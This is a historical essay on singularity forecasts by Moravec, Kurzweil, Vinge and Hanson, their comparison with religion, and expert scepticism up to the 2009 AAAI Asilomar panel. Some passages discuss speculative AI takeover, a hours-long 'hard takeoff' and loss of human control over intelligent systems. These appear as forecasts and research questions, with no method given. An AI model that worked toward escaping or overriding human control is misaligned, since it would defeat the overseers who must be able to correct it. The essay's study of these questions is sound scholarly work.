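While the leaders of AI research were learning to avoid large promises, Hans Moravec, who directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, forecast in *Mind Children* (1988) that robots would reach "human equivalence" in about forty years. He followed that book with *Robot* (1999). Ray Kurzweil, who had invented a reading machine for the blind and a line of music synthesizers, made similar forecasts in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Both men based their forecasts on the falling price of computing. They also offered readers a way to escape death, which made their forecasts much easier to compare with religion than Good's.

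### Dates from the price of computing

Moravec estimated how much computing a brain does by starting with the retina, because engineers could already imitate some of its functions. The retina sends about a million signals to the rest of the brain. He reckoned that a program would need about 100 operations each time it reproduced a signal, and would have to reproduce every signal ten times a second, for a total of a billion operations per second. He judged that the whole brain does about 10,000 times as much work, or ten trillion operations per second.

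The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in February 1990, reported that Moravec's robots would need a thousand times the power of the best computers then in existence, and a million times the power of those robotics researchers were using. Moravec expected computing power per dollar to double every two years, so a millionfold increase, or about twenty doublings, would take about forty years.

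With this method, even large errors about the brain have a limited effect on the forecast date. If the brain does a thousand times more computation than Moravec thought, computers need ten more doublings, and the date is delayed by only twenty years. Errors about the trend affect the date much more.

Kurzweil instead estimated the brain's computing power at 20 million billion calculations per second, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. Moravec preferred his own lower figure because it was based on how much computing the most efficient program would need to do the same job as a few hundred neurons, without imitating each one. Kurzweil offset his higher figure by projecting faster growth in computing power. Under what he called the law of accelerating returns, the doubling time itself gets shorter.

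| Book | Estimated power of the brain (operations per second) | Machines equal people |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, *Mind Children* (1988) | 10 trillion | about 2028 |
| Moravec, *Robot* (1999) | 100 trillion | about 2040 |
| Kurzweil, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) | 20,000 trillion | about 2029 |
| Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) | 10,000 trillion | 2029 |

Kurzweil reserved the word "singularity" for 2045. He expected the machines built that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

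Moravec predicted that a computer capable of ten trillion operations per second would cost $1,000 by 2030, and by 2017 a graphics card of about that power cost $699. In his 1999 book, Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 computer would reach a much higher speed by about 2020, and that forecast was too high by a factor of a hundred or more.

A fast computer still needs a program, though, and in the 1990s writing one looked like the bigger problem. Holt (1998), in *Dr. Moravec's Cabinet of Wonders*, a review of *Robot*, pointed out that IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, but no computer could move the pieces around the board as any child can. Moravec had spent much of the 1970s on a robot that could cross about fifteen meters before it lost its way. Alexander Chislenko, a contributor to Hanson's 1998 discussion of Vinge, imagined that engineers could already model the intelligence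 of a small insect and would have a million times the memory and speed in forty years. Without better design methods, he wrote, "all we'll get is a lot of very fast insects".

Moravec expected robots to retrace the evolution of animals in four generations, with the mental powers of lizards, mice, monkeys and finally people. He thought each generation would sell well enough to pay for the next, beginning with a vacuum cleaner that could find its own way around a house. This is an ordinary industrial forecast, which someone could believe or doubt without thinking about religion.

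### Uploading and the resurrection of the dead

In the other half of *Mind Children*, Moravec described an operation in which a robot surgeon opens the patient's skull and simulates a thin layer of the brain on a computer. The patient presses a button to switch between the tissue and the simulation. Once the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and goes on to the next layer. The patient stays conscious throughout. Eventually the skull is empty, the old body dies, and the patient has a new one "of the style, color, and material of your choice".

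Moravec wrote this passage in the second person, making the reader the patient. His readers could hope to be saved individually if they lived long enough, whereas Good had written about what machines would do to the human race and left his readers no personal prospects except perhaps extinction. Moravec also thought that future computers might run the equations of physics backward, recover every detail of the past and bring back everyone who had ever lived. Penrose called this a total misconception, because nobody could ever know the present state of the world accurately enough.

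By the end of *Robot*, superhuman minds have spread from Earth and are converting matter and space into computation, while replaying human history in full detail. Lindsey's account of the last days also includes a bodily change for those who live to see it, the return of the dead, and a universe remade down to its atoms. The religion scholar Robert Geraci later built a full analysis on such parallels.

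Early reviewers of Moravec's *Mind Children* mostly compared it to things other than the Rapture. In his New Yorker review, *No Loyalty to DNA*, Leithauser (1989) treated Moravec's robots as a new branch on the tree of life. Penrose found its brain surgery horrific and called much of the book science fiction. A Washington Post reviewer thought it the most lurid book that Harvard University Press had ever published. Ten years later, Holt took the promise of immortality as the key to Moravec's ideas. He compared it to the Greek cult of Orpheus, whose followers believed that the soul belonged among the stars and could return there only by renouncing the body. Moravec had told a reporter that he resented his own bodily drives, and he wrote of minds "transmigrating" into robots. But Holt also enjoyed the book, and ended by regretting that he would probably die too early to be uploaded.

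Kurzweil tied his dates to survival even more closely. *Is the singularity near?*, a blogger's report on a 2006 conference at Stanford, quotes his definition of the singularity as a period that will transform the human life cycle, "including death itself". In 2004 Kurzweil and the physician Terry Grossman had published a book of advice on diet and supplements to help middle-aged readers live until the technology arrived. The novelist Cory Doctorow discussed the two books together in an article that the Lifeboat Foundation has put online. He could not decide whether the belief system was technological or spiritual. He wrote that if you live right, you will see "a moment of Rapture when your flesh will slough away".

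### Who first called it the Rapture

People usually credit the phrase "rapture of the nerds" to the Scottish science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, a character in his novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds". The statistician Cosma Shalizi quoted that wording in *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds* (1999). MacLeod probably did not invent the phrase. His friend, the novelist Charles Stross, said in an online discussion, Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb's *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), that MacLeod had picked it up elsewhere, though Stross couldn't remember where. Stross had helped to spread the version with "of", which he credited to MacLeod in 2008 and used as the title of a 2012 novel written with Cory Doctorow.

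The joke is older than the novel, and the oldest surviving example seems to come from singularity enthusiasts themselves. The Extropians were a mostly Californian group of libertarians who hoped to live forever, travel through space and upload their minds. McClellan (1995), *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the London Observer, had already called them a cult. On 2 December 1996 Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist on their mailing list, complained of too much "singularity-worship". He wrote that many members regarded the singularity as inevitable, easy and "Destiny itself", with no better grounds than Marxists had for expecting the dictatorship of the proletariat, and he asked for a well-researched paper. Another member agreed in Forste (1996), *Singularity-worship*, and said he was distressed at how far discussion of "the Rapture, er, I mean, Singularity" had taken over the list.

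Yudkowsky, then seventeen, answered in the same thread about six hours later. He said he could see why his views looked like religious ecstasy, but he derived them from experience and "not from the tradition of the Apocalypse". He had found the work of people smarter than himself almost impossible to understand, and had seen that being better at some kinds of work made progress in them much faster. He thought the same would hold for increasing intelligence, so there would be a singularity. This is recognizably Good's argument. But he also told his opponents that "every quibble is extrapolation from the simply mortal", meaning that any argument they could bring came from a merely human mind. Nobody can answer an argument of that type, and it is a better reason to compare him with a prophet than anything in his forecast. Later that month another member, Hara Ra (1996), remarked that the discussion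 turned into theology if one replaced "Powers", Yudkowsky's word for superhuman minds, with "God".

The critics on the list also worried that people who expect superhuman minds to solve everything may stop working on anything. Yudkowsky replied in the same message that he wanted people to build such minds as soon as possible, and asked how that would lead to inactivity. Three days later Sandberg guessed, without data, that the idea would make 95 percent of people passive.

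The word "technorapture" was in print by the end of the 1990s. Williams (1999), in *On our way to the technorapture*, called it an Extropian joke, and reviewed *Robot* alongside a book about Americans who expect the end of the world. Stewart Brand, the founder of the Whole Earth Catalog, reported in *The Clock of the Long Now* (1999) that some enthusiasts had a consensus date of about 2035 for the "techno-rapture". The image came from Vinge's 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*, in which a few people come out of suspended animation and find that everyone else on Earth has vanished. Evangelical novels about the Rapture begin in much the same way. Sullivan (2005), in *Which Singularity Don't You Want?*, reminded other science-fiction readers that Vinge had used the disappearance as a plot device.

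Sullivan also noticed that the nerds in *The Cassini Division* turn out to be right, which people who quote MacLeod tend to forget. They do upload themselves, and the uploads are conscious. The character who makes the joke is their enemy, and she destroys their descendants. Hanson (2000), in *MacLeod's Cassini Division*, saw that "people like us are clearly the bad guys" but still thought the book was well written.

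### The 1998 symposium on Vinge

Several contributors to Hanson's symposium raised the religious comparison without prompting, and most of them liked the idea of a singularity. Brin, who grouped Vinge with Marxists and Freudians under his term "techno-transcendentalism", observed that such hopes often go with contempt for the society around the believer and a wish for salvation outside a culture that is "often unkind to bright philosophers, or nerds".

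The Australian writer Damien Broderick had written a book about the singularity, which he called the Spike. He admitted that people had heard similar claims before, in "Apocalyptic religious revelations of End Time and Rapture", and thought it a pity that the dates fell so close to those of the superstitious. He asked whether the idea might be a cargo-cult delusion, but didn't think so, because the Spike called for "not reverence but hard thinking and public dialogue". Max More, the Extropians' founder, wrote that the singularity combined technological excitement with the essence of Christian apocalyptic hopes, and that people should examine it critically for that reason. Another contributor wanted to rename it "the transcendence" or "the transcension" because he thought the word "singularity" encouraged people with apocalyptic tendencies, though both alternatives also sound religious.

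Broderick also reported a more careful version of Sandberg's complaint, which distinguished three ideas of the singularity: a transformation into something more than human, a point where rising progress starts to slow down, and a horizon beyond which people can't predict. Sandberg thought the transformation was the most dangerous idea. He said people who held it tended to end discussions by saying that nobody could know anything about the world afterward, just as believers do by saying "It is the Will of God". He also said that seeing the event as destiny made people feel helpless.

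Sandberg's use of the comparison is better than MacLeod's joke because he identified a particular bad habit that anyone could check for among the enthusiasts. Hanson confirmed that they had it, writing that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked people who tried to analyze what would come after the singularity. He asked Vinge to rebuke them in return. Vinge retreated from "unknowable" a few weeks later, which suggests that the criticism worked.

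The symposium's strongest objections did not involve religion. Hanson argued that people make the easiest improvements first, so each further gain is harder. Computers had made engineers much more productive for decades, yet progress in chips had not sped up, because the design problems had become harder too. More asked why machines of human intelligence should quickly produce anything smarter, when a world full of human intelligence had not. Chislenko had noticed that forecasters always extrapolate whichever quantity is rising fastest. They had started with population and its hyperbolic "law", then moved on to energy use and space travel as each trend slowed, and were now extrapolating computer speed, which he expected them to lose interest in soon as well.

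### Penrose, Searle, Noble and Lanier

Academic critics outside these circles had made quite different arguments. Penrose complained in 1990 that people like himself, who doubted that thinking is computation, were accused of mysticism and risked being called unscientific. Moravec assumed that thinking is computation, a view known as strong AI, and Penrose replied that scientists could reasonably hold either of two other views.

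John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, accepted that a computer could in principle simulate everything a brain does, and so control a robot as a person would, but he denied that this would make it conscious or able to understand anything. His best-known argument imagines a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rule book that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in response to those he receives. The man's answers might be perfect, but he understands none of them. When Searle reviewed Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999, he applied the same argument to the chess computer Deep Blue. He argued that the machine manipulated symbols that meant nothing to it, and that only its programmers and opponents knew they stood for chess moves. In Searle's view, Kurzweil had confused simulating a mind with having one, and faster computers would not turn the simulation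 into a mind.

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose argued that conscious thought depends on some physical process that no computer can simulate. He appealed to Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. Mathematicians can see that some of these statements are true, he argued, so they must be doing something other than following rules. Critics answer that mathematicians may be following rules they can't fully state or know to be consistent, in which case the theorem doesn't support his conclusion. Moravec took up the dispute in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* (1995), a review of Penrose's next book.

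Only Penrose's position contradicts the forecast. If Searle was right, Moravec's robots could still arrive on schedule and take over, and Penrose drew the gloomy conclusion that unconscious machines would then rule the planet. Searle's argument does count against uploading, because Moravec's operation might produce a convincing imitation of the person without consciousness. Penrose objected to the push-button test because a patient who gradually lost consciousness would also gradually lose the ability to notice. But if strong AI was correct, Penrose conceded that Moravec's case "might not be an absurdly unreasonable one", though forty years might be too short.

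David Noble, a historian of technology, gave the religious comparison its most scholarly form in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). He traced a tradition from medieval monasteries through Francis Bacon to the twentieth century, in which Christians came to see the useful arts as a way to recover the godlike powers Adam had lost in the Fall. He argued that modern engineers inherited this ambition, often without knowing where it came from. He found it in nuclear weapons, space flight, genetic engineering and AI, and cited Moravec's immortal minds as an example. He objected on political grounds, arguing that people who are trying to escape the human condition build things that do little for ordinary human needs. The critic Mark Dery had said something similar about Vinge and Moravec. According to Kirkus Reviews (1995), he thought the promise of "deliverance from human history and mortality"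 led believers to overlook poverty and environmental damage.

Noble's history is evidence about why people work on AI, but it is poor evidence that they will fail. In one of his own examples, some of the people who built rockets had religious hopes for space travel, and the rockets still reached the moon. Edward Rothstein, a critic at the New York Times, drew on more relevant evidence when he responded to a talk by Kurzweil in Weisberg and Rothstein (2000), *Information Technology Symposium*. He began with an Isaac Asimov story in which a computer outlives the universe and then says "Let there be light". But he placed Kurzweil in the tradition of technological prediction and observed that nearly all such predictions had been wrong, as Kurzweil acknowledged in his own book.

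Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who had helped develop virtual reality, combined the two kinds of criticism in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000). He used the term "cybernetic totalism" for a set of beliefs he found common among his colleagues, including that people are no more than information-processing patterns. The last belief on his list was an eschatology in which computers would soon become masters of matter and life, perhaps around 2020. He feared that it could become as influential as Marxism or Freudianism, and that people would lower their own standards to see intelligence in machines.

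Lanier thought the forecast was wrong because of software. He argued that processors kept getting faster, but programs got bigger, slower and no more reliable, so the hardware gains were largely wasted. The novelist Neal Stephenson, quoted in apenwarr's *Neil Stephenson on the singularity* (2012), agreed that without useful software fast hardware is "nothing more than a really complicated space heater". This argument was fair for programs that people write line by line, and it explained why cheaper computing had brought so little progress in AI. It was weaker for programs that learn. Penrose had noted in 1990 that Moravec discussed machines that learn from experience but never specifically mentioned neural networks. Engineers eventually used the extra computing power to train very large neural networks, which made hardware matter as much as Moravec had expected.

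### Hofstadter's symposium at Stanford

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), doubted the forecasts until the 2020s but thought they deserved a public hearing. On 1 April 2000 he brought eight speakers to Stanford University to discuss "Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100?" According to the announcement, which the Foresight Institute reproduced, two distinguished computer scientists had independently written serious books predicting that machines would overtake people "intellectually and spiritually". The announcement raised the question of whether this was reasonable fact or complete fiction.

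The two scientists, Kurzweil and Moravec, both came. The others were:

- Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems
- Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher
- Kevin Kelly, an editor at Wired magazine
- John Holland and John Koza, who had developed programs that improve by a kind of natural selection
- Frank Drake, an astronomer who searched for signals from other civilizations

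An audience member described the day in The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000). Between 700 and 800 people turned up, more than the hall could hold. Hofstadter told them he had called the meeting for selfish reasons, because he wanted ideas to help him make sense of it all. He also said he had stacked the deck by inviting people who were already open to the possibility that machines could be conscious, since he did not want another debate about it. That left out the position of Searle and Penrose, the best-known academic critics. His own question was who "we" would be in 2093, or in 2493.

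The panel then disagreed about the dangers of new technology. Joy had just published an article in Wired warning that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could all produce things that copy themselves, and that small groups could misuse them without rare materials or large factories. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work. Moravec answered that the chance of stopping them was "essentially zero", because every small improvement gives its owner an advantage over competitors. He expected society to develop defenses, much as animals had evolved immune systems. Merkle said that responsible people had better develop the technologies first. When Joy asked him whether nanotechnology favored attack or defense, Merkle avoided a clear answer. Kurzweil read out a mock press release in which Joy gave up all work on software and hardware, but before the discussion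 ended he conceded that unrestricted research on everything was probably naive.

Others doubted the question's premise. Kelly argued that new species seldom replace old ones and usually find their own niches, so people were more likely to redefine themselves than to disappear. He later posted his talk on The Technium as *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* Holland thought that AI was stuck and needed a new idea.

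Joy accepted much of what Kurzweil predicted and was appalled by it. A wish to live forever would not lead someone to expect catastrophe from machines, so wishful thinking can't fully explain why people found the forecasts credible. Religious habits of mind could still be part of the explanation, since prophecies of the end have always included catastrophe. After the event, Hofstadter told The Integrity Papers' correspondent that he had heard nothing new of the kind he was looking for.

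### Kurzweil's answer

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil replied to the charge that his views were religious. The writer George Gilder had described them as a substitute faith for people who have lost their traditional one. Kurzweil found this understandable and agreed that there were at least apparent similarities, but he wrote that being a singularitarian was "not a matter of faith but one of understanding". He said that he had not been looking for a new faith and had begun studying technological trends for the practical reason that an inventor has to finish a product when its parts are cheap enough. The trends led him to a theory of how technology develops, which in turn led him to think about death and the purpose of life.

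This is a reasonable answer to Gilder, who had made a claim about motives. It doesn't support the dates, which depend on the trends and on an estimate of how many operations per second are equivalent to a brain. Kurzweil also didn't try very hard to distance himself from religion. He accused traditional religions of rationalizing death as a good thing, and the same chapter includes a conversation with Bill Gates about whether the world needs a new religion. Kurzweil thinks it does, though one without a charismatic leader. When Gates asks whether this religion has a God, he replies, "Not yet, but there will be."

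## 2008 and 2009: engineers and AI researchers state their reasons for disbelief

By 2008 Kurzweil's book was a bestseller, and filmmakers were turning it into a movie they described as "a true story about the future". Two professional bodies took notice that year. In June IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, published a special report on the singularity. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society for AI, set up a panel of leading researchers to consider the field's long-term future. Earlier critics had mostly written alone, in book reviews and letters. The magazine and the panel brought together several dozen experts, who gave most of the reasons for disbelief that critics have used since.

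### Waiting for the Rapture

The special report opens with IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture*, by Glenn Zorpette, the executive editor. He began with the age-old wish to escape death. Many singularitarians, he wrote, expect to upload their minds to computers within a few decades and so never die, which is why people also called the singularity "the rapture of the geeks". He was also annoyed that other journalists ran credulous stories about the singularity. He thought editors lose self-respect when they run a story about UFOs, but they accepted the singularity because some of its advocates had impressive achievements, usually in fields unrelated to neuroscience or biology.

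Zorpette, a journalist, doubted Kurzweil's conclusion that some people then alive would live indefinitely "because we all know it's wrong." He followed this assertion with four reasons. He wrote that Kurzweil's followers extrapolate too freely, reason badly, and misunderstand neuroscience, physiology and philosophy. "Most of all", he wrote, they predict marvelous advances within a period just short enough to give themselves hope of living forever.

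Zorpette directed these charges at the version of the singularity that promises immortality, and acknowledged that other versions leave it out. The charge that mattered most to him therefore applies to Kurzweil but not to Good. Penrose had denied that any computer could do everything a brain does, but Zorpette called the brain "a very powerful and very odd computer" and expected engineers to re-create all its functions eventually, including consciousness. He therefore disagreed with Kurzweil mainly about the date. He contrasted the 25 years that believers hoped for with a wait of 400 years, and gave no calculation for either.

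### Nordmann on extrapolation

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt Technical University, developed the charge of careless extrapolation at length in *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008). He began by denying that technology was accelerating. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, airplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer. Child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80 percent during her life. Nordmann, who was born in 1956, could point to the spread of computing, the birth-control pill and men walking on the moon, "with little to come of it".

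The result of comparing lists of inventions depends on who makes the lists. One reader of the article shared Nordmann's impression at first, then tried to write down what had changed since about 1957 and posted dozens of items, from pacemakers to container shipping. Child mortality is better evidence because it is a measurement, but it doesn't clearly show faster progress in the grandmother's time. In Germany, infant mortality fell by roughly 90 percent between 1956 and 2008. Far fewer babies were dying in 1956 than at the start of the grandmother's period, so medicine saved fewer of them in absolute terms. Whether progress slowed depends on whether one thinks the percentage decline or the number of lives saved matters.

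Believers in the singularity like to show a chart in which productivity grows slowly for millennia and then rises sharply after 1750. Nordmann attributed the rise to capitalism, which creates new markets and divides labor ever more finely, and he denied that this was the same as technological progress.

His stronger objection was that even a real acceleration does not justify extending the curve forever. Moore's law, in the form he used, is the observation that computing power doubles every 18 to 24 months. It had held for decades partly because chipmakers adopted it as a plan and spent enormous sums to keep to it. The engineers doing this work expected to reach physical limits, and many feared they soon would. He complained that singularitarians assumed nanotechnology would remove these limits, and then applied the same curve to biology and the study of the mind, where it had never been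 established.

Nordmann gave an example that we can now check. In 2002 people could send 2 bits per minute from the brain to a computer, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that such links would be as fast as speech by 2020, and a 2002 US government report had suggested something similar. Nordmann replied that users had to concentrate intensely to send anything, and that nobody could remove this obstacle without learning much more about how particular thoughts correspond to brain processes.

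In 2023 two American teams reported surgical implants that turned a paralyzed patient's attempts to speak into words, at 62 and 78 words per minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation. The enthusiasts were wrong about 2020, but much less wrong than Nordmann's mockery suggests. The researchers got around the obstacle he had named without needing a theory of thought, by recording the signals that control the muscles of speech and training software to decode them.

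Nordmann also had a theory about why nobody had stopped the singularitarians. He argued that experts are skeptical of extraordinary claims in their own discipline, but large projects now combine physicists, physiologists, electronics engineers and economists, who have to trust one another's statements. Researchers who want funding have little reason to challenge a grand vision that includes them. This may well explain some of the idea's popularity. But experts who dismiss a forecast that draws on several disciplines are also relying on trust for most of it, so the argument does not particularly support disbelief.

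The reader with the long list also found the main gap in the article. He wrote that a history of accelerating technology would be evidence for a singularity but is not a necessary condition for one. The real question was whether people could get enough processing power to produce an AI that improves itself, and Nordmann had hardly discussed it.

### Hanson and Vinge disagree

Hanson agreed with Nordmann about the recent past and still expected a singularity. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* he noted that the world economy had grown at a fairly steady rate from 1950 to 2003, and that the data gave little support to the idea of a recent acceleration. He argued from a few sudden jumps in much longer records:

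- For about two million years people lived by hunting and gathering, and their numbers doubled about every 250,000 years.
- After the adoption of farming, the doubling time fell to about 900 years.
- After the Industrial Revolution, the world economy came to double about every 15 years.

Growth therefore became about 250 times as fast at the first jump and 60 times as fast at the second. Hanson wrote that if a third jump followed the same pattern, the economy would double in somewhere between a week and a month, though his own figures give about three weeks to three months. He estimated the date of the jump in two ways. The hunting economy doubled nine times and the farming economy seven times, so the industrial economy, which had already doubled ten times, would be overdue for a jump. If the industrial economy instead doubled sixteen times, as the size of animal brains did before humans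 appeared, the jump would come by around 2075.

Hanson then looked for an innovation large enough to cause such a jump. Most innovations couldn't, because each sector of the economy is too small. Even perfect nanotechnology would only cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which made up less than 10 percent of US output. Wages accounted for about two thirds of income in rich countries, so a cheap substitute for human workers would affect nearly everything. He thought the most likely substitute within a century was a computer copy of a particular human brain, made by scanning it neuron by neuron.

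Machines had replaced human workers for centuries without causing explosive growth. Hanson argued that this was because they had so far made the remaining human work more valuable. For example, a factory that builds cars by machine needs good designers even more. He pictured human jobs as land and machine jobs as a rising sea. Most workers gain as long as the sea advances slowly. But if it reaches a wide plateau, where machines are nearly as good as people at many jobs at once, a small further rise floods the whole plateau. Manufacturers could then produce machine workers as fast as they produce computers, and the price of those workers would fall as fast as computer prices.

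Copies of ordinary human minds would be enough for this forecast, so it doesn't depend on a smooth exponential curve or an intelligence explosion. Its weak point is that it rests on only two earlier jumps, which are too few to establish a pattern, and the records behind the first are very uncertain. Hanson acknowledged this, though he thought it would be foolish to ignore the patterns altogether. In the printed version he "expects" a break greater than the Industrial Revolution. He pointed out afterward that his last draft had said only that one might come, so the editors seem to have wanted a bolder claim.

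Vinge, who had the last word in the issue, now counted five routes to superhuman intelligence, any of which could succeed by 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*. Since his 1993 list he had added a "Digital Gaia", a worldwide network of tiny processors embedded in everyday objects. He also thought a "hard takeoff" was likely, in which a research group finally gets an experiment right and transforms the world within hours.

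He gave two reasons for thinking this possible. Malicious software can spread very fast, as the Slammer worm did in 2003, and humans came to change the world far faster than other animals could. Neither reason supports "hours" very well. Slammer copied itself onto machines that all had the same flaw, and it did not become more capable as it spread. Humans took many thousands of years to outpace other animals, so their example makes a large change in speed plausible but is weak evidence of how quickly that change would come.

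### The brain and the poll

John Horgan, a science journalist who had written a book about how the mind resists explanation, argued that scientists had not worked out the neural code, the rules by which electrical pulses in neurons become perceptions, memories and decisions. Without those rules, knowing how many operations the brain performs per second isn't enough to build a mind, let alone transfer one. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi also wrote for the issue. They thought a machine would one day be conscious but agreed, in Zorpette's summary, that people knew almost nothing about how the brain creates consciousness.

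Horgan's argument is strong against uploading, which nobody has achieved, and against Hanson's copied brains. Hanson admitted that modeling every type of neuron part might take longer than the scanning or the hardware. He expected researchers to succeed because they had already modeled some parts with modest effort, but that is weak evidence that they can model the rest. Horgan's argument fails, however, against machines that reach human abilities in other ways. Engineers have since built programs that converse fluently and write software, even though neuroscientists still haven't deciphered the neural code.

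Horgan also called the singularity a religious vision, not a scientific one, and wanted engineers to work on poverty, disease and climate change instead. He interviewed Yudkowsky that year and later admitted in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that the interview had not gone well. He wrote that he was forever astonished by smart people with preposterous beliefs, and gave as examples Yudkowsky and the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead.

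Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took a position between the two sides. He was sure that people are machines and that engineers would eventually build equally intelligent ones, but he expected this to happen gradually rather than in a single sudden event. Unlike most of the issue's other contributors, he set specific goals for machines: a two-year-old's ability to recognize objects, a four-year-old's command of language, a six-year-old's manual dexterity and an eight-year-old's understanding of other people.

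The magazine also polled a number of well-known technologists and scientists. The psychologist Steven Pinker, asked when the singularity would occur, answered "Never, ever". He argued that being able to imagine a future doesn't make it likely. Writers in his childhood had promised domed cities, jet packs and nuclear-powered cars, and none had arrived. He added that raw processing power does not magically solve problems. His warning is useful to anyone who relies on imagination alone, but he picked only failed predictions and left out others from the same period that came true, such as moon landings and pocket telephones.

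Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, was also skeptical but said he didn't know why. Douglas Hofstadter, eight years after his symposium at Stanford, doubted that the singularity would happen in the next couple of centuries. Jeff Hawkins, the designer of the Palm Pilot who later turned to brain theory, gave the best argument. He expected intelligent machines but no runaway process, because intelligence depends on training and experience as well as design, and both take time. A machine that designed a better machine would still have to educate it. This suggests that *k*, the number of further improvements each improvement leads to, might be small, or that those improvements might be slow to take effect. Hanson would have answered that one well-trained machine can be copied as often as anyone likes.

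Nine years later, IEEE Spectrum put similar questions to another group in *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017). Crowder (2017) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one respondent expected computers to match the brain by 2029 and another in "maybe many hundred years".

### The AAAI panel

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of AAAI, commissioned the society's panel and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. In its charge to the panel, AAAI named Good and Vinge and asked the members to address the "myths and potential realities" behind public anxiety about AI. None of the 25 members came from the groups that promoted the singularity. They included Tom Mitchell, who had written a standard textbook on machine learning; Sebastian Thrun, whose driverless car had won a desert race in 2005; Andrew Ng of Stanford;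 and the British philosopher Margaret Boden.

They worked in three subgroups. David McAllester's covered the pace of progress and the possible loss of control, Milind Tambe's covered shorter-term disruptions, and David Waltz's covered ethics and law. After months of emails and phone calls, nineteen members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. Good, whose idea they were reviewing, died six weeks later. In July, several members presented the results in an hour-long session at IJCAI, an international AI conference, whose program lists it as *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures*.

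The chairs had chosen Asilomar partly because molecular biologists met there in 1975 to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. Horvitz and Selman (2009) qualified the parallel in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, an interim report published in August. They wrote that the biologists had faced sudden progress and had recently paused their own experiments, whereas AI had advanced steadily and its scientists found the pace "somewhat disappointing". They attributed any sense of urgency to people outside the field, citing Kurzweil's book and the coming movie as an example.

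McAllester's subgroup wrote the passage that people later quoted. Its members thought that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists focused on radical outcomes, utopian or catastrophic, and overlooked the ordinary opportunities and problems of AI. The panel was skeptical overall of an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and the large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The subgroup proposed telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely, "sharing the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm", and turning attention back to problems that people could act on sooner.

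The report gives almost none of that rationale. Horvitz and Selman noted that the pace of AI had been disappointing and that the alarm came from outsiders, and said that the panelists had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion. They did not say which step of Good's argument the panelists rejected, or what probability "low likelihood" meant. The interim report mentioned a forthcoming final report, but none had appeared when a book reprinted the text in 2012, and AAAI's page on the panel still has only the interim report and some slides.

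Two other recommendations fit poorly with the proposal to reassure the public. Some panelists wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different kinds. According to the report, technical work should give a better idea of how likely each kind was. The panelists also broadly agreed on the value of research into understanding and verifying what complex systems will do, to avoid unexpected behavior. A person can reasonably doubt a vague idea and still want it studied, but it was odd to recommend a campaign to reassure the public before anyone had done the study.

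The panelists were also less united than the word "overall" suggests. McAllester chaired the subgroup that advised reassurance, but his own view was more alarming than anything in its findings. When someone wrote to ask about the missing rationale, he replied that many people had supported the wording, but that he personally thought nobody should dismiss the possibility of an "AI chain reaction" in the next few decades. "I am trying my very hardest to make it happen," he added. Barbara Grosz, another member, later gave a talk on the panel and the longer study that grew out of it. The findings in her slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, include differences of opinion among AI researchers about loss of control, and technical surprises that might bring a jump in abilities.

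Horvitz himself used the comparison with religion. In July 2009 he told the New York Times that technologists were offering almost religious visions, and that their ideas resonated with the idea of the Rapture. In a radio interview he said that expecting one of his experimental programs, a virtual receptionist, to lead to a machine that takes over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a Boeing 747 on its own. Asked whether he found the singularity ridiculous, he said no, and that he had mixed feelings. (Kites did lead to airplanes, with engineers to help. Good's question was what happens when machines do the engineering.)

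By 2014 Horvitz had persuaded Stanford University to host a hundred-year study of AI. In *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) listed loss of control among the study's topics and wanted researchers to find out whether it was possible and what might lead to it. He still thought the anxieties might be unwarranted, but he no longer proposed to start by telling people that they were.

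The panel's other two subgroups had a better record, since both raised subjects that have since become ordinary matters of policy. Tambe's subgroup warned that criminals and hostile governments might use AI to learn about individuals over long periods and then secretly act against them, and it recommended defensive research before anyone tried this. Waltz's subgroup considered who would be liable for the mistakes of autonomous systems and how people would respond to machines that display feelings they do not have.

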